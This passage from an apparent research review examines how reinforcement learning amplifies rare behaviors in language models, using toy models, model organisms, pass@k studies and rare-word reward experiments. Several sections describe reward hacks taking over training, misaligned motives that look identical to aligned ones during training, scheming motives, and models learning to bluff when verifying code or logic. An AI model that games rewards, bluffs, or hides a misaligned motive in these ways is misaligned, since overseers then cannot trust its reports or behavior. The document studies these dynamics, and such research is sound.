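
Barzdukas and colleagues had already proved that, with gradual updates and exact gradients, the ratio between two equally rewarded behaviors keeps shifting toward the more common one. Their proof shows that the difference between e raised to the negative of one behavior's score and e raised to the negative of the other's never changes. It follows that if two successful behaviors start at 2 percent and 1 percent and the rest are failures, the second is still at about 2 percent when the first reaches 97 percent, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1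 to about 50:1. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would stay at 2:1 and they would finish at 67 and 33 percent. Whether a rare successful behavior can grow along with a more common one therefore depends on the update rule.

In Geodesic's second model, a reward hack always works and earns 1.0, while honest work succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and earns 0.8 on average. The hack comes to dominate if the two start equally common, but the model learns honest work first if the hack starts rare enough. For instance, with 79 percent failures, 20 percent honest work and 1 percent hacks, the average reward is 0.17, and the score for honest work rises about 15 times as fast as the score for the hack.

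This advantage is temporary. When honest work has replaced nearly all the failures, the average reward is close to 0.8 and only the hack's reward is higher. The hack then grows at the expense of honest work, but because the reward gap is 0.2, it grows only a fifth as fast as it would against a behavior with zero reward. With enough training it takes over, because exact gradients in this model always lead to the behavior with the highest reward. A developer who stopped the run earlier would see an honest model. In an actual run, the whole gap would come from the fifth of tasks that the model cannot solve honestly, so the mix of easy and hard problems would affect how soon a hack took over.

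Chance has a large effect when updates use samples instead of exact gradients. Geodesic ran many simulations from the same starting point, where two behaviors earned the same reward and were equally likely. With small batches and a high learning rate, some runs ended with one behavior dominant and some with the other. A behavior that happened to appear more often in the first few steps became more likely, so training sampled it more often later. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the runs differ less. From some starting points in the hacking model, exact gradients led to honest work, but some runs with sampled updates sampled the hack early and learned it. So even if one run doesn't learn the hack, another run from the same checkpoint might.

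Geodesic's last toy model concerns motives. A model may complete a coding task to help the user or to get a high score, and a reward based on the finished code is the same in either case. The toy model has three ways of thinking, one ineffective, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned ones succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one mostly fails the intended task elsewhere. The math is the same as in the first toy model, so whichever of these two starts out more common comes to dominate. Runs with different starting mixtures behaved indistinguishably throughout training, but only those where the aligned motive started out more common than the misaligned one showed good behavior outside training.

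Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models have only three options and one task, and their exact dynamics depend on the softmax form. In practice, two motives may also not earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a model with a scheming motive might sometimes defect during training and lose reward, in which case a faithful motive could become dominant from a much lower starting share.

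### A test with planted policies

Barzdukas and colleagues tested these ideas on model organisms, which are models built to exhibit a particular failure. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice science questions correctly when the prompt carries label A and refuses when it carries label B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels. After SFT, the model chose each name about half the time.

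They then ran GRPO only on prompts with label A, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the name. The share of Alice responses rose to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under label A and fell from 40 percent to zero under label B. Training on label B produced the opposite result. The model could still answer the same questions under the other label, so the loss came from choosing a different character. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 46 to 92 percent under the trained label and falling from 44 percent to zero under the other.

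A variant replaced the names with languages. Under label B, a model that reasoned in English refused, and one that reasoned in Chinese answered correctly. RL on label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning from 42 to 97 percent, although the reward checked only the final answer. Under label A, which was not used in RL, the share also rose from 40 to 95 percent, and correct answers fell from 55 to 11 percent. RL can therefore amplify an unrewarded trait that accompanies a rewarded one and carry it over to prompts outside the training set.

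Two larger tests started with less common policies. One had 20 characters, with an average share of 5 percent, and each answered under three of six labels. RL on three of the labels raised the share of the only character that answered under all three to nearly 100 percent, even though nine others answered under two of them.

The other test compares two behaviors that earn equal reward. In the SFT data, 80 percent of responses came from a character that answers questions dated up to 2024, 15 percent from one that answers up to 2025, and 5 percent from one that answers up to 2026. RL on questions dated 2025 rewards the last two equally. The 2025 character's share rose to 81 percent, so its ratio to the 2026 character was at least four to one, compared with three to one in the SFT data. This is consistent with the theorem, but the share is only slightly higher than a constant ratio would give.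 A second round of RL on questions dated 2026 then raised the 2026 character's share to 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

These experiments confirm that RL can select among policies a model already has. They provide less evidence about how rare a policy can be and still be amplified, because SFT gave every policy a clear label and a substantial initial share, far above 1 in 10,000.

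### Predicting whether bluffing will spread

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked whether measurements of the starting model can predict which of two behaviors will become dominant. For example, a model that checks programs for bugs can call a buggy program correct, which is a bluff, or call it buggy and give an input that makes it fail. A test can confirm the second answer but cannot prove a program correct, so a reward may reinforce bluffs.

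Let the bluff always earn b, and let an honest attempt earn r when its evidence is valid, which happens with probability p. If h is the probability of the honest verdict, a group of n rollouts gives that verdict an expected push of

(n − 1) h(1 − h)(pr − b).

This has the same form as the growth equation, with pr − b as the reward gap. The starting rates affect the size of the change, but its direction depends only on whether pr/b is above or below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honesty would survive if the ratio was above 1 and collapse if it was below 1.

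Their main task used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and the bluff is to claim that it does without a valid proof. They also trained two models on Python programs and one on school mathematics, where the model gets the guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at most 20 percent of the relevant test items, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60 percent. For each side of the threshold, the table shows the nearest ratio at which all runs had the same outcome. "Sharpened" models had already been trained with RL that rewarded only valid evidence, and "depth" means proof length.

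| Starting model and task | p | All runs collapse at pr/b | All runs survive at pr/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

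No run above 1 ended in collapse. Four of the six complete ranges contain the predicted threshold, and two lie just below it. The ranges for code are wide, and most of their endpoints are based on only one run each. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps.

The experiment also shows how quickly a fairly rare behavior can spread. Before RL, the depth-2 model gave the honest verdict on 99 percent of the statements that did not follow. By step 40 of RL at a ratio of 0.80, it gave the honest verdict on only 1 or 2 percent of them.

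Honesty survived in some runs below the threshold because training raised p. At a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty on the depth-2 task fell sharply in all four runs, to as low as 6 percent in one, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. By then p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the current ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between honest attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out. As a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same expected reward at the start. Better attempts then got no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all nine lottery runs below the threshold. In nine matched runs with the checker, honesty survived in five and ended between survival and collapse in two.

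Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. At 0.93, two runs with the checker looked alike through step 30, but only one had recovered by step 100. In a simulation that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted to other runs, the outcome was uncertain from about 0.92 to 0.95. For the depth-3 model at 0.92, the simulation gave each run a 4 to 13 percent chance of recovering. They recorded this prediction before the three runs finished, and none of the runs recovered.

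Shared weights caused a second departure. Reinforcing "derivable" on statements that do follow, where it is the right answer, also made the model say it where it was a bluff. Gradient measurements on the depth-2 model showed that an update on one kind of statement moved the verdict on the other almost as much as on its own. Runs just above the threshold therefore became less honest before they recovered, with honesty on Datalog falling from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent. Adding Adam's momentum to the calculation predicted the turning point to within four to eight steps. Counting bluffs in the starting model would not have revealed this effect of reinforcing the same answer on prompts where it was correct.

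The same coupling sets an upper limit on useful rewards. At a ratio of 3, both code models became better at reporting bugs but also more often called correct programs buggy. After 100 steps they recognized 45 and 52 percent of correct programs, down from 80 and 74 percent. The thresholds also depend on the algorithm. These runs did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that doing so would move the depth-2 threshold from pr = b to r = b, so that honest attempts could win at a lower payoff.

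A behavior can vanish from an evaluation and still return. In one code run at a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder reported none of 337 buggy test programs as buggy at steps 30 and 40, but reported 1 percent at step 60, 32 percent at step 80 and 39 percent at step 100. The evaluation always took the most likely token, while training sampled at temperature 1, so honest attempts could still occur during training and earn the reward.

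## What repeated sampling shows about the limits of RL

A model that scores higher after RL may have learned to solve new problems, or it may be more reliably solving problems it used to solve only occasionally. Accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers therefore sample hundreds or thousands of responses per problem before and after training, so they can find solutions that the starting model produces only rarely.

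### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they started with Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the RL-trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that uses GRPO and rewards only correct answers. Two others, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were known for strong results on hard problems. The largest k was 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on some harder ones, including AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition.

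At k = 1, the RL-trained models scored higher. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, the RL-trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points disappeared. The pattern was the same on the programming and visual tasks.

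In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, longer training widened the base model's lead in pass@256 on held-out competition problems. Pass@256 fell from 69.1 percent before training to 68.3 percent after 150 steps and 63.9 percent after 450, while pass@1 rose from 10 to 25 and then 28 percent. On MATH500, an easier benchmark of 500 problems, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4 percent after 450.

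Two problems are enough to make the pass@k curves of the starting model and the RL-trained model cross. Suppose the starting model solves one problem in 5 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, and RL raises the first rate to 80 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3 to 40 percent, while average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent. RL has made one rare solution common and eliminated a rarer one, and the model solves no problem that it couldn't solve before.

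The lists of solved problems fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL increases how often a model produces solutions it already sampled before training, and that the starting model's abilities limit what RL can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve above the starting model's.

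Repeated sampling gives better evidence about which problems a model can solve than about how it solves them. Pass@k records only whether a model solved a problem, so a lucky enumeration counts as much as an elegant proof. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured how well the starting model predicted the RL-trained model's responses. It predicted them about as well as its own more typical responses, but this test covered only two problems with 16 responses each.

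Methods can also disappear without affecting pass@k. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL version on six benchmarks. Pass@64 barely changed, from 75.4 percent before RL to 76.0 percent after, but the entropy of the first calculation, a measure of its variety, fell by 30 percent.

### Problems gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach by what it produces within a sampling budget, as Li and Liu did with accessible support. A question belongs to a model's empirical support if at least one of n responses passes the check. Comparing the supports of the base model and the RL-trained model shows which questions both models solve, only one solves, or neither solves.

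*The Invisible Leash?* mainly tests ProRL, an NVIDIA recipe for RL runs lasting thousands of steps. ProRL's developers, four of whom also co-wrote this paper, had argued that long training expands what a model can solve. The ProRL comparison used 8,192 responses per question in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects. The table gives the revised paper's counts for ProRL and four larger models.

| RL-trained model | Both solve | Only RL model solves | Only starting model solves | Neither solves |
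|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. For the second version of ProRL, the ratio is 3.6 to 1, but the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841, so there were more questions to lose than to gain. The rates of loss and gain are much closer than the counts. RL lost 6.8 percent of the questions the starting model had solved and gained 5.7 percent of those it had missed.

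Rewarding correct answers does not inevitably cause these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that the KL-regularized optimum, described in the previous section, multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor of at least 1. Pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k. Actual training departs from this optimum because each update uses a few sampled responses and changes weights that all questions share.

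### Which tokens RL promotes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, looks for new behavior at the level of single tokens. The team had RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B answer competition problems, then compared each version's next-token probabilities with the starting model's at every position in the answers. The two distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO version and more than 98 percent for the SimpleRL version.

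The team then examined the positions where the models differed most. RL had mostly changed the order of tokens that were already plausible. The trained model's top token was among the starting model's top three at over 80 percent of these positions for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of the DAPO model's top tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the starting model, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did.

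These few token changes account for much of the improvement. In one experiment, the starting model generated AIME24 answers, but the SimpleRL version chose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4 percent, raised accuracy from 8 to 25 percent, which matched the SimpleRL model. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens per response raised accuracy to 44 percent.

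Yet a response made of plausible tokens can still be very unlikely as a whole. Suppose the starting and trained models differ strongly at 100 positions in a response, and the starting model gives 5 percent of the tokens there a probability below 0.01. It would choose all five of those tokens less than once in 10 billion attempts. It may reach the same answer in other ways, so its success rate can be far higher, but the trained model's route may be extremely rare. The Qwen Pilot team also cautions that the rare cases where training promotes an unlikely token may matter, since the stronger DAPO model has more of them.

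### Falling pass@k can hide new skills

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference from falling pass@k. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 12.5 percent, and at that rate pass@256 is practically 100 percent. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that training happens to sample. Pass@256 can therefore fall overall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

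Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems, then tested it on 976 problems from other benchmarks. The final model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the starting model had missed in 256 attempts, but failed on 152 of the 711 that the starting model had solved. Most of the loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

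Chance explains some of these changes. If a problem's success rate has not changed and its two batches of 256 samples contain one success in total, that success is equally likely to be in either batch. If they contain five, the probability that all five are in the later batch is 3 percent. Only three of the 38 gains had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. If success rates had not changed, gains and losses should roughly balance, so the net loss is real. However, most individual gains are uncertain.

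Chen and colleagues also report that 68 of the missed problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they drew only one batch from the starting model. If the success rate on a problem stayed constant at 0.5 percent, the model would have a 28 percent chance of never solving it in that batch and a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once at each later checkpoint.

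Their training experiments are more persuasive. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, penalizing the sampled failures, pass@256 rose above its starting level on the harder benchmarks. The model could already solve many of those problems with enough samples, since even at a pass@256 of 99 percent, eight rollouts all fail 87 percent of the time. A refined version of the method matched or exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, so RL can raise pass@1 without narrowing the range of problems a model solves.

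*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems the starting model rarely solves. In its simplified model, training can settle on a wrong answer before it has sampled the rare correct one. The *F-GRPO* simulation showed the same danger for unsampled correct actions.

### Lucky answers and easy tests

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Guessing could favor the starting model, whose answers are more varied.

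To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The starting model then had sound solutions to five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL-trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the conclusion because a model can almost never guess a program that passes every test.

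In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. According to Wu and colleagues, RL shows a clearer benefit for correct reasoning under this measure. Answer format, however, can make RL look more beneficial than it is. On the puzzle tasks in Reasoning Gym, ProRL's starting model often gave answers in a form the checker did not expect, while ProRL, which had trained on such tasks, usually used the right form. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, because better formatting would otherwise have looked like new skills in some cases.

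Easy benchmarks leave little room for gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 96.2 percent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so RL could add at most 19 problems to those it solves. The 7B starting models in the table above already solved every AIME 2025 problem within 8,192 attempts.

ProRL argues that RL is more likely to expand the set of problems a model can solve in domains where the starting model has had less training. Results on some Reasoning Gym tasks, which the table leaves out, support this. On boxnet, a planning task, the ProRL model solved 49 percent of problems within 16,384 attempts, while its starting model solved 35 percent. On other tasks, the starting model caught up with or overtook the ProRL model as the number of attempts grew. In leg counting, the ProRL model solved 28 percent of problems on one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but within 1,024 attempts the ProRL model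 solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

### Longer runs, larger groups and tool use

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually surpass the starting model. In their tests, raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt and continued training it with 512. Its mathematics performance rose again, whereas more training with 16 rollouts lowered it.

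Liu and colleagues argue that larger groups helped because they left fewer correct responses unsampled, as in the *F-GRPO* simulation. They conclude that some apparent limits of RL come from using too few rollouts. The experiment shows that a plateau in one run need not be a limit. It does not establish that the improved model solves problems the original model could never solve, since better performance could also come from amplifying rare solutions.

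The starting checkpoint also affects the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, although many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues observed occurred at more than 32 attempts. When the model first went through SFT on solutions to the same questions, RL raised pass@1 but did not improve pass@k at larger k. A likely reason is that SFT had already taught the model many of the solutions that RL would otherwise have found.

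RL may extend a model's abilities further on tasks with several rounds of tool use. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the trained model's lead widened as k rose to 64, and it gained five of 100 problems and lost one. It also gained five and lost one on questions that need two independent searches. In mathematics, which it was not trained on, it gained three and lost three.

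If gains and losses were equally likely, at least ten of the twelve changes in the two search categories would be gains only about 2 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts, and 64 failed attempts do not rule out a success rate as high as 4.6 percent. They also found that RL had shifted the model toward search strategies it already used.

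*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for search agents, which scored higher with two attempts after RL than with 16 before it. This too could reflect either new skills or much more frequent use of existing ones.

The distinction between gaining a new ability and improving an existing one is less clear for problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can let a model solve problems it previously couldn't by making familiar steps more reliable. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it solves the whole problem 12 percent of the time. Measured by pass@1,024, this would almost certainly look like a new ability, although the model could already perform every step.

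### How rare a success pass@k can detect

Whether a problem counts as solvable depends on the model's success rate per attempt and on the number of attempts, k. The table gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Success rate | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 81% |
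| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The share of problems a model appears able to solve can rise a lot as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. On Reasoning Gym's dice problems, the ProRL starting model solved 48 percent within 1,024 attempts, 86 percent within 4,096 and all of them within 8,192. Stopping at 1,024 attempts would have made about half of these problems look unsolvable for the model. Yue and colleagues accept that a model would find any solution given an astronomically large k, but reply that their starting models succeed at practical values of 128 or 1,024. This supports their claim about the problems those models solved, but it doesn't rule out rare successes on the problems they missed.

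Sampling settings can also hide successes. Wu et al. and Chen et al. used the same temperature and top-p as Yue et al., so all three studies could miss solutions that depend on a very unlikely token, no matter how large k was.

RL training can sample a general strategy that repeated sampling on one problem would probably miss. The run by Chen and colleagues drew about 1.1 million rollouts, or roughly 150 for each training problem, so testing one of those problems with 256 samples gives the model more attempts at it than training did. But a strategy that works on many problems can appear in any of the 1.1 million rollouts. If its rate is 1 in 100,000, it should appear about 11 times during the run, while 256 samples on one problem have only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. A pass@k of zero therefore sets a likely upper limit on the success rate under the prompts and settings tested, but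 it does not prove that RL cannot find and amplify the behavior.

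## Experiments that reward an output of known rarity

A direct way to study rare behavior is to choose one output, measure how often the starting model produces it, reward it, and see whether it becomes more common. Two experiments from 2026 did this and reached opposite conclusions. Clay and colleagues rewarded the film quotation and concluded that RL with a sparse reward has a strict threshold, because a model that initially produced the line about 0.5 percent of the time failed to learn it. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect rewarded single words in stories. They concluded that no starting rate is low enough to be safe, because a word that initially appeared in 0.16 percent of responses rose to almost half of them.

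### The same models at different starting rates

Because the four Qwen models differ in more than their starting rates, Clay and colleagues also changed the rate within each model. They raised it by running SFT on a mix of 20 percent target line and 80 percent other film lines, and lowered it by reversing the SFT objective, so that each update made the line less likely. They then applied the same sparse reward to every version. A response that contained the line earned 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text.

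| Model | Original starting rate | After RL | Raised starting rate | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The versions with a lowered rate never produced the line in 10,000 samples, before or after RL.

Qwen3-1.7B ended at 10 percent when it started at 0.48 percent, and at 98.7 percent when it started at 14 percent. Model size can't explain this difference, but the starting rate may not be the only cause, because SFT on film lines probably also made near-misses of the quotation more common. For Qwen3-1.7B, these runs show only that the starting rate needed for success is somewhere between 0.48 and 14 percent.

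A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. Finding no matches in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.03 percent, and also with one in a billion. Clay and colleagues don't report how many rollouts they sampled in the quotation runs, so one cannot calculate the chance that Qwen3-8B ever produced the line during training.

The reward curve of the original Qwen2-7B stayed low for about 40 steps and then rose steeply. Clay and colleagues call the low period an exploration plateau, but the model probably found the line almost immediately. By the waiting-time formula in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that produces the line at a rate of 3.52 percent needs about two groups of 16, on average, to get one with mixed rewards. The line's rate was therefore probably growing slowly for most of the 40 steps.

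The waiting-time laws give a rough estimate of how long the smaller models would have needed to train. If Qwen3-1.7B had the same growth constant as Qwen2-7B, its plateau would have lasted about 260 steps with raw advantages, or about 110 with advantages divided by the standard deviation. A run long enough for a model that starts at 3.52 percent can easily be too short for one that starts at 0.48 percent.

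### One word in a story

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128, or 12,800 responses if the batch size counts responses. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded one word that the prompt did not mention. The researchers chose the words by trial and error so that some suited such a story and others hardly fit.

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Equivalent count in 640 samples | Steps to reach 50% |
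|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Every starting rate in the table is a multiple of 1/640, and 640 is five batches of 128. The rates therefore probably come from 640 samples, in which "Tuesday" appeared once. The 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is roughly 0.004 to 0.9 percent. The intervals for "copper" (0.04 to 1.1 percent) and "ocean" (0.1 to 1.4 percent) cover most of that range, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

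The success of "Tuesday" makes a starting rate at the bottom of its interval, 0.004 percent, unlikely. At that rate, the whole run would have had only a 40 percent chance of sampling the word even once. Prime Intellect tested nothing rarer. A run of this size would have a 12 percent chance of sampling a word with a starting rate of 1 in 100,000, and a 1.3 percent chance at 1 in a million. The experiment shows that a starting rate of a few tenths of a percent does not prevent amplification. The claim that no behavior is too rare to be amplified is an extrapolation from the way growth works, and it is too strong for a run of fixed size.

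The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its match rate rose twentyfold, from 0.48 percent to about 10 percent. "Ocean" started at 0.47 percent and reached half of all responses in 44 steps. A match earns at least 0.5, so at a match rate of 10 percent the average reward would be at least 0.05. Clay and colleagues describe the reward curve of Qwen3-1.7B as flat at zero, but 0.05 is easy to miss on a plot from 0 to 1.

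The tasks also differ, since a story has hundreds of places where one extra word could go, while the quotation requires a whole sequence of tokens. Learning rates, group sizes and run lengths may have differed too. Any of these differences could change the lowest starting rate from which a behavior grows in a given run, even if there is no rate below which growth is impossible.

### Observed and predicted waiting times

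The word experiment also roughly tests the three waiting-time laws. The next table shows each law's predictions for the other words, with its unknown constant set so that it predicts exactly 18 steps for "midnight".

| Word | Observed | Raw advantages | Divided by standard deviation | Constant rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| midnight | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
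| ocean | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| copper | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | just over 100 | 165 | 58 | 28 |

No single law fits all the words, because the common ones match the constant-rise law but the rare ones took much longer than it predicts. From "midnight" to "Tuesday", the starting rate falls tenfold and the wait grows 5.6-fold, which is between the predictions of the laws for raw and divided advantages. Once most groups lack the behavior, the divided law no longer holds and the wait becomes proportional to 1/π₀. The change from "copper" to "Tuesday" seems to fit this pattern, since the measured rate halves and the wait slightly more than doubles. But each of the lowest rates is based on only one to three hits, so the fit could be a coincidence.

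Apart from the near tie between "ocean" and "copper", the table shows that halving the starting rate adds more steps when the rate is already low. It adds about three steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". Prime Intellect instead reports that the relationship flattens below 1 percent because an early "search" phase takes up most of the time. If "search" means waiting for a first example, it explains little of the delay. At 0.47 percent, a batch of 128 contains "ocean" 0.6 times on average, so training probably sampled it within the first few steps. "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps at first. As with the quotation, most of the delay was the time the word took to become common after it was first sampled.

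The words differ in more than their rates. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed what the stories were about. "Iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" declined. Prime Intellect describes this as a move from fairy tales toward more specific adventure stories. This larger change may partly explain why "Tuesday" took longer, so the delay can't be attributed to rarity alone.

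*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an accidental version of this experiment in ChatGPT, whose use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, use of the words also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. The case confirms that a reward can unintentionally make a production model use a word more often, but it doesn't help to locate a rarity threshold because OpenAI gives no absolute starting rate.

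### The stalled mathematics problem

Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly from a starting rate of 3.52 percent, but in a second experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model with a slightly higher starting rate improved much less. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, whose answer, 117, is the number of integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. With a sparse reward, the success rate rose from 3.92 to 10.2 percent. After SFT on the correct solution had raised the starting rate to 26.6 percent, training with the same reward increased the success rate to 85.9 percent.

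These percentages come from 128 samples each, so the original model went from 5 correct answers to 13. If the true rate had not changed, a difference this large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. The starting rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 8.9 percent. The comparison with the quotation, whose rates come from 10,000 samples, is therefore less reliable than the two decimal places suggest.

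Apart from chance, a solution probably spreads more slowly than a quotation because every success on the quotation reinforces the same words, while successful solutions can differ from one another. A long derivation that happens to reach 117 also shares much of its text with derivations that don't. Successes were also scarce, since at a rate of 3.92 percent a group of 16 attempts has a 47 percent chance of containing at least one. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes the same bottleneck on hard training problems. A problem's success rate rose by 16 to 18 percentage points by the next visit if the model had solved it in one to six of eight attempts, and by 5 points or less if it had solved none or all. This evidence suggests that progress is slow and irregular at a rate near 4 percent, and a longer run might well have succeeded.

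### What partial credit changed

With a dense reward, the same model went from 3.92 to 92.2 percent on the competition problem. The judging model gave the five steps of the solution increasing credit, from 0.05 for setting up the algebra to 0.25 for noticing that one pair had been counted twice. The correct answer earned 1, and the answer 118, which results from missing the double count, earned 0.6. Clay and colleagues deducted 0.3 for going around in circles and 0.5 for failing to present a final answer in the required format. Some of the trained model's solutions combined steps differently from the solution used for SFT.

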